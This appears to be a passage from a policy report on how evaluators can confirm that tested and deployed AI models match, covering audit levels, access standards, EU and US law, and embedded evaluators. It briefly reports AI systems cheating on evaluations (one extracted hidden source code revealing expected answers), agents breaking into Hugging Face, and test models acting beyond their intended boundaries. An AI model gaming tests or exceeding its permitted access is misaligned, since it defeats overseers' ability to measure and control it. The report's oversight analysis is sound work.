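|---|---|---|
| Who needs the weights | Only the provider | The provider and the verifier |
| Cost of checking an answer | 41 to 50 times the original computation with Sable, which does not hide the weights | Less than the original computation |
| Are the weights the same? | Yes, for the whole-number version in the proof | Yes, within the tolerance |
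| Are the settings the same? | Only those the proof covers; FlashProve, for example, accepts an answer that the provider cut short | Yes, if the log is complete, though small changes can pass |
| Is this the deployed model? | Only if the provider proves live answers | Only if the verifier samples live answers |
| Does every user get it? | Only if any user can demand a proof | Only if the log includes every user and the sample is random |

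As with an attested test, a developer could prove a high benchmark score for one set of weights and then serve customers a different model. South and colleagues say that proving a benchmark score is enough to confirm a scientific result, because it shows that a model with that score exists. To show that customers are using that model, the provider has to link the answers they receive to the same commitment.

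Random challenges make this link stronger over time, because each one is another chance to catch an altered answer. Customers must choose which answers to challenge only after receiving them, because a provider that knew the choices in advance could use the committed model for just those answers.

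## Contracts, standards and laws that govern researchers' access

Developers have so far offered attested hardware, proofs, or logs for re-running computations in only a few projects. Evaluators of closed models usually have to rely on the developer's statement of which snapshot they are testing, the terms of a contract, and what a few of its staff tell them.

The consequences of being caught lying also deter developers, which gives outside researchers some protection. If a leak, a lawsuit or a later test exposed the lie, the developer might lose customers, and evaluators might no longer vouch for its models. This deterrent works only if somebody can discover the lie and is free to talk about it, which depends on contracts, professional standards and the law.

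### What METR disclosed about its evaluations

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer safeguards (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning. It mentions no test of its own to confirm that the API served the final checkpoint, or that OpenAI later released that same checkpoint.

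METR also had to rely on OpenAI's figures to judge how capable the model was. It normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, when it discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

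METR did the work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR's informal understanding was that this review would check only for confidential information, and the review did not lead METR to change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

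METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic supplied all the non-public evidence METR received: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, all of which Anthropic only summarised for the public. METR had seen some of this material through other projects. It "did not review the appropriateness of excluding this information", but readers can at least see which conclusions depend on Anthropic's honesty.

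Other evaluators have had less time to investigate. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluator could strengthen a report like METR's with little extra work by saving some of the model's answers. After the release, she could send the same prompts to the public service from an ordinary account and compare the two sets of answers, as Model Equality Testing does. The saved answers would need to come from the version with its normal safeguards on, because a version without them should answer differently.

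### Four levels of assurance

The proposal that deals most directly with dishonest developers is *Frontier AI Auditing*, led by the research institute AVERI with contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, among others. It sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify:

| Level | Typical length and access | Does the auditor check that the tested and deployed models match? | What the auditor assumes about the company |
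|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions | Not required | Its statements are largely true |
| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, logs and staff interviews | Yes, by statistical comparison | It is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Years; full internals and continuous monitoring | Yes, through continuous monitoring | It has not compromised the monitoring |
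| AAL-4 | Continuous; attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Yes, with evidence designed to withstand cheating | It may be trying hard to cheat |

At AAL-1, an auditor could miss any intentional concealment. The auditor could justifiably conclude, for example, that three weeks of API testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to fit this level, since it relied on API access and the company's written answers.

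The requirement to check that the deployed model matches the tested one begins at AAL-2. Its main purpose is to catch configuration drift, in which the deployed system gradually diverges from the one auditors examined. The auditor would build a statistical signature of the tested model and look for it in the public service. If she used an account the company could not link to her, she could also catch the company giving her a different model altogether, though she might still miss a change confined to one subject.

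Auditors at this level can also ask to examine and remove all of a system's safeguards, but they have to know a safeguard exists to ask about it. An AAL-2 audit of Fable 5 would have found the hidden limits if Anthropic had listed them, but might well have missed them otherwise.

Even AAL-3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would cheat at every opportunity. At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams would work without shared dependencies, inspect buildings at short notice and offer rewards to whistleblowers. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this to verifying arms-control treaties. Such an audit should reveal even fairly small hidden training runs and "shadow" systems that the company runs without safeguards.

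Deeper audits cost more. The same report loosely estimates that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was ready for use, and AAL-4 looked possible by late 2027 if large investments began soon. The report recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That is a reasonable place to start, but auditors at AAL-2 still assume that nobody is deceiving them.

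An audit can also go out of date within days if the company changes a model or the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. This would account for later changes, which a one-off comparison of models cannot do, but only if auditors learn of them. Below AAL-3, auditors often depend on the company to announce changes.

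### Standards for access

Three other proposals say more about what evaluators should receive than about how they can confirm it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help them comply with EU law, promises evaluators "appropriate" access. That can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and the Code does not spell out what each phrase requires. Charnock and colleagues drafted three levels of access to match the three phrases:

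- AL1, for minor updates and low-risk models, provides black-box access and basic information, such as the system prompt and the tools that the model can use.
- AL2, for models with much greater abilities, adds grey-box access and details such as the sampling settings.
- AL3, for major leaps in ability or release decisions that depend on the evaluation, adds white-box access and the design of the software that assembles prompts and runs the model as an agent.

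This is the researchers' reading of the Code, and the EU has not adopted it. An evaluator with AL3 access would know a lot about the served configuration and could compare that information with how the public service behaved. But none of the three levels requires the developer to prove that its description is accurate or that the tested and deployed models match. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive.

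The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator of a public product could argue that she needs to know which configuration she has been given, but the wording is about access and does not in itself oblige a developer to prove that the configuration is the public one. AEF-1 can also be used as a format for disclosure, and Transluce plans to report the conditions of its forthcoming work at OpenAI this way.

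*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), focuses mainly on what could go wrong for a developer that gives outsiders access to its models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert consulted 39 experts, with financial support from Google, and identified seven risks. Someone might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. Evaluators might also leak information by accident, have their login details stolen, or keep their access after the work has ended.

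None of the framework's seven categories covers a developer that secretly swaps the model, so the framework does not address how to prove that the tested and public models match. Some of its security principles could make checking harder. Hurel and colleagues recommend access that expires after a set time, which is sensible protection against theft. But an evaluator whose access ends before the release cannot run new tests on both models to compare them, so she would have to save reference answers from the tested model before her access expires.

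### What the law covers

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing this access or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

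A developer that gave the Commission a deliberately weakened model would therefore risk a large fine. Access to source code would help the Commission's experts find such a change, because any rule that singled out their account would be in the serving software, even if their test questions didn't reveal it. The developer could still hand over code that differed from what it ran, so the experts would need to inspect the code on the live servers or compare the output of the code they were given with that of the public service.

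The Act does not give academics or nonprofits a similar right. As Hurel and colleagues explain, the Code of Practice commits companies that sign it to give independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. Access can include the model's internal parts and versions without safeguards. A company that secretly supplied a different model would almost certainly break that commitment, but the evaluators would have to detect the swap using the same methods as any outsider.

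California's SB 53 mainly regulates what developers tell the public. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from frontier models or about how the developer manages those risks. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

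A developer would probably break the law if it trained a special snapshot to fail tests on biological weapons, gave it to an evaluator, and published the low score as evidence that the released model was safe. The company would have misled the public about a catastrophic risk. Giving a benchmark operator an unusually good coding model would probably not break the law, since programming scores are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. The law would also be hard to apply to Fable 5's limits, because Anthropic had described them in the system card.

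SB 53 leaves enforcement to California's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If an honest test result would delay a release at a cost of $50 million, a single $1 million penalty would not deter a developer even if exposure were certain. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion, so cheating would be expected to cost more than it saved if the chance of exposure were above about 4%. These sums leave out the damage to the company's reputation, which could be greater than either penalty.

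California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, ITPro reported, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The case is about what OpenAI's models did and doesn't suggest that OpenAI altered a model for researchers. But courts, unlike evaluators, can order companies to hand over internal records, which are a likely place to find evidence of any hidden change.

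US consumer-protection law also bans deceptive business practices, and that ban might apply to a company that advertised one model's score but sold a different model. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, had opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies by October 2026, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, but this requirement does not in itself make a hidden change to a model unlawful, and auditors might not find one. An auditor at AAL-1 would accept the company's account of what it served, while an auditor at AAL-2 would compare the tested and deployed models.

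The White House accord of September 2026 creates weaker obligations. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies committed to using independent external auditors, but Tom's Guide points out that the arrangement is voluntary. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes President Trump encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Altering a model for an auditor would go against the purpose of the accord, but the accord would not make it unlawful, and the auditor the company had chosen would have to discover the alteration.

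### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months. They could read a routing rule in the source code, or ask an engineer why the tested snapshot differs from the released one. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

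Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its pledge. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

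METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding customers' conversations protects their privacy, but it also limits what METR can learn about covert modification. If its staff suspected that Anthropic was weakening answers on a certain subject, and they could read the serving software, they could search for the rule and follow a test request through the system without seeing anyone's conversations. But they would need traffic records, or at least a reliable count, to find out how often the rule had affected customers. METR's access resembles that of Anthropic's risk teams, who may not be able to see all of the serving software themselves.

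OpenAI's first agreements, announced in November 2026, are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will examine the internals of models during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's control over them. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi calls the projects worthwhile but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The projects also do not set out to compare what evaluators, customers and staff receive.

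Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce cautions that this is not comparable to an employee's access. Transluce can request more access, and will report publicly what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

Under one term, Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If it found that a model used by OpenAI's staff behaved much worse than the public version, it could report this to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public. OpenAI understandably wants to keep unreleased products secret, but the restriction covers the models that other outsiders have the least chance of examining.

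Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

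OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo may ask to speak to more people, but if anyone else approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

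This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, since an employee may be mistaken about a system that someone else built. It also makes tips about covert modification harder to use. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a hidden rule exists. If the code is outside Apollo's scope and OpenAI won't confirm the claim, the public would learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### Who chooses, pays and approves

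Developers select their embedded evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason not to displease them. OpenAI also has to approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic funds that work directly. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

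Many evaluators are small nonprofits that need funding for this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period when they move between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Public funding or an industry-wide fee could work if the company couldn't choose a more lenient auditor each year.

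Developers have also tried to control what evaluators publish. In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, quotes unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. It still reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

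The dispute is difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, the wording of a hidden system prompt may be valuable to competitors but may also explain why a model failed a test. A workable compromise would let the company redact the wording and let the evaluator report that the prompt existed, which requests it affected and how much it changed the results.

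Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publication. For a security flaw, this prevents criminals from using the report as a guide. But a company can use that time to remove a covert modification, leaving nothing for anyone else to confirm. An evaluator who finds one would have to preserve evidence of the original behaviour and report the modification even after the company had removed it.

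Security gives developers a stronger reason to restrict access than embarrassment does. In an August 2026 statement on cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) reported incidents at two outside testing partners, where the test configurations and controls had let increasingly capable models act outside the test's intended boundaries. OpenAI has good reason to tighten controls on such work, but if evaluators can use only the machines and accounts it supplies, they will depend even more on its word about which model they are testing.

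Two separate tests would reduce that dependence. One would measure dangerous abilities on a strictly contained version of the model, and the other would check safeguards and settings on the ordinary public service.

### Forethought's pledge and system spec

Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade a model's answers only under certain conditions. Companies would also have to disclose any conditional intervention prominently, so a mention in Section 1.5 of a 319-page system card would not be enough.

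Several companies publish a model spec, a document describing how they want a model to behave. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude's Constitution, instructs Claude to help as well as it can or be open about where it is falling short. The hidden limits in Fable 5 were applied outside the model and worked against that instruction. Forethought suggests that companies apply the same standard to the whole service, or publish a separate "system spec" for it.

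A system spec would give evaluators specific promises to test. If a company promised every customer the same system prompt and reasoning budget, two researchers could check by comparing their accounts, and the company could not dismiss any difference as an ordinary business decision. A false promise might also make the company liable under laws on misleading statements, which are hard to apply when a company has said nothing.

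The pledge is narrower than this report's definition of covert modification because it covers only changes that apply under certain conditions. A provider that secretly gave everyone a cheaper, compressed version of a model would not break it. A company might also object that full disclosure helps people evade its safeguards, as Anthropic argued in June. The pledge could partly address this by requiring the company to disclose that it alters answers on a subject, but not the classifier's threshold. Users would still not know which answers the company had altered, so it would also need to mark them.

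Forethought accepts that a promise alone offers rather weak protection, and expects outside verification to follow. Until then, the main check would be employees who see the company break its promise. Forethought thinks it should be as reasonable for them to report a hidden intervention as to report a violation of the model spec. The promise would help by making it clear that the company had said it would not intervene in this way.

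Recent dismissals at OpenAI may discourage employees from speaking up. In autumn 2026 the company dismissed three staff members, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

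SB 53 protects some employees, chiefly those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. Outside evaluators are not among those recipients, so an employee who told an embedded evaluator about a hidden modification could not count on the same protection. An engineer who maintains the routing software might not qualify at all, though she would be one of the few people likely to know about the modification.
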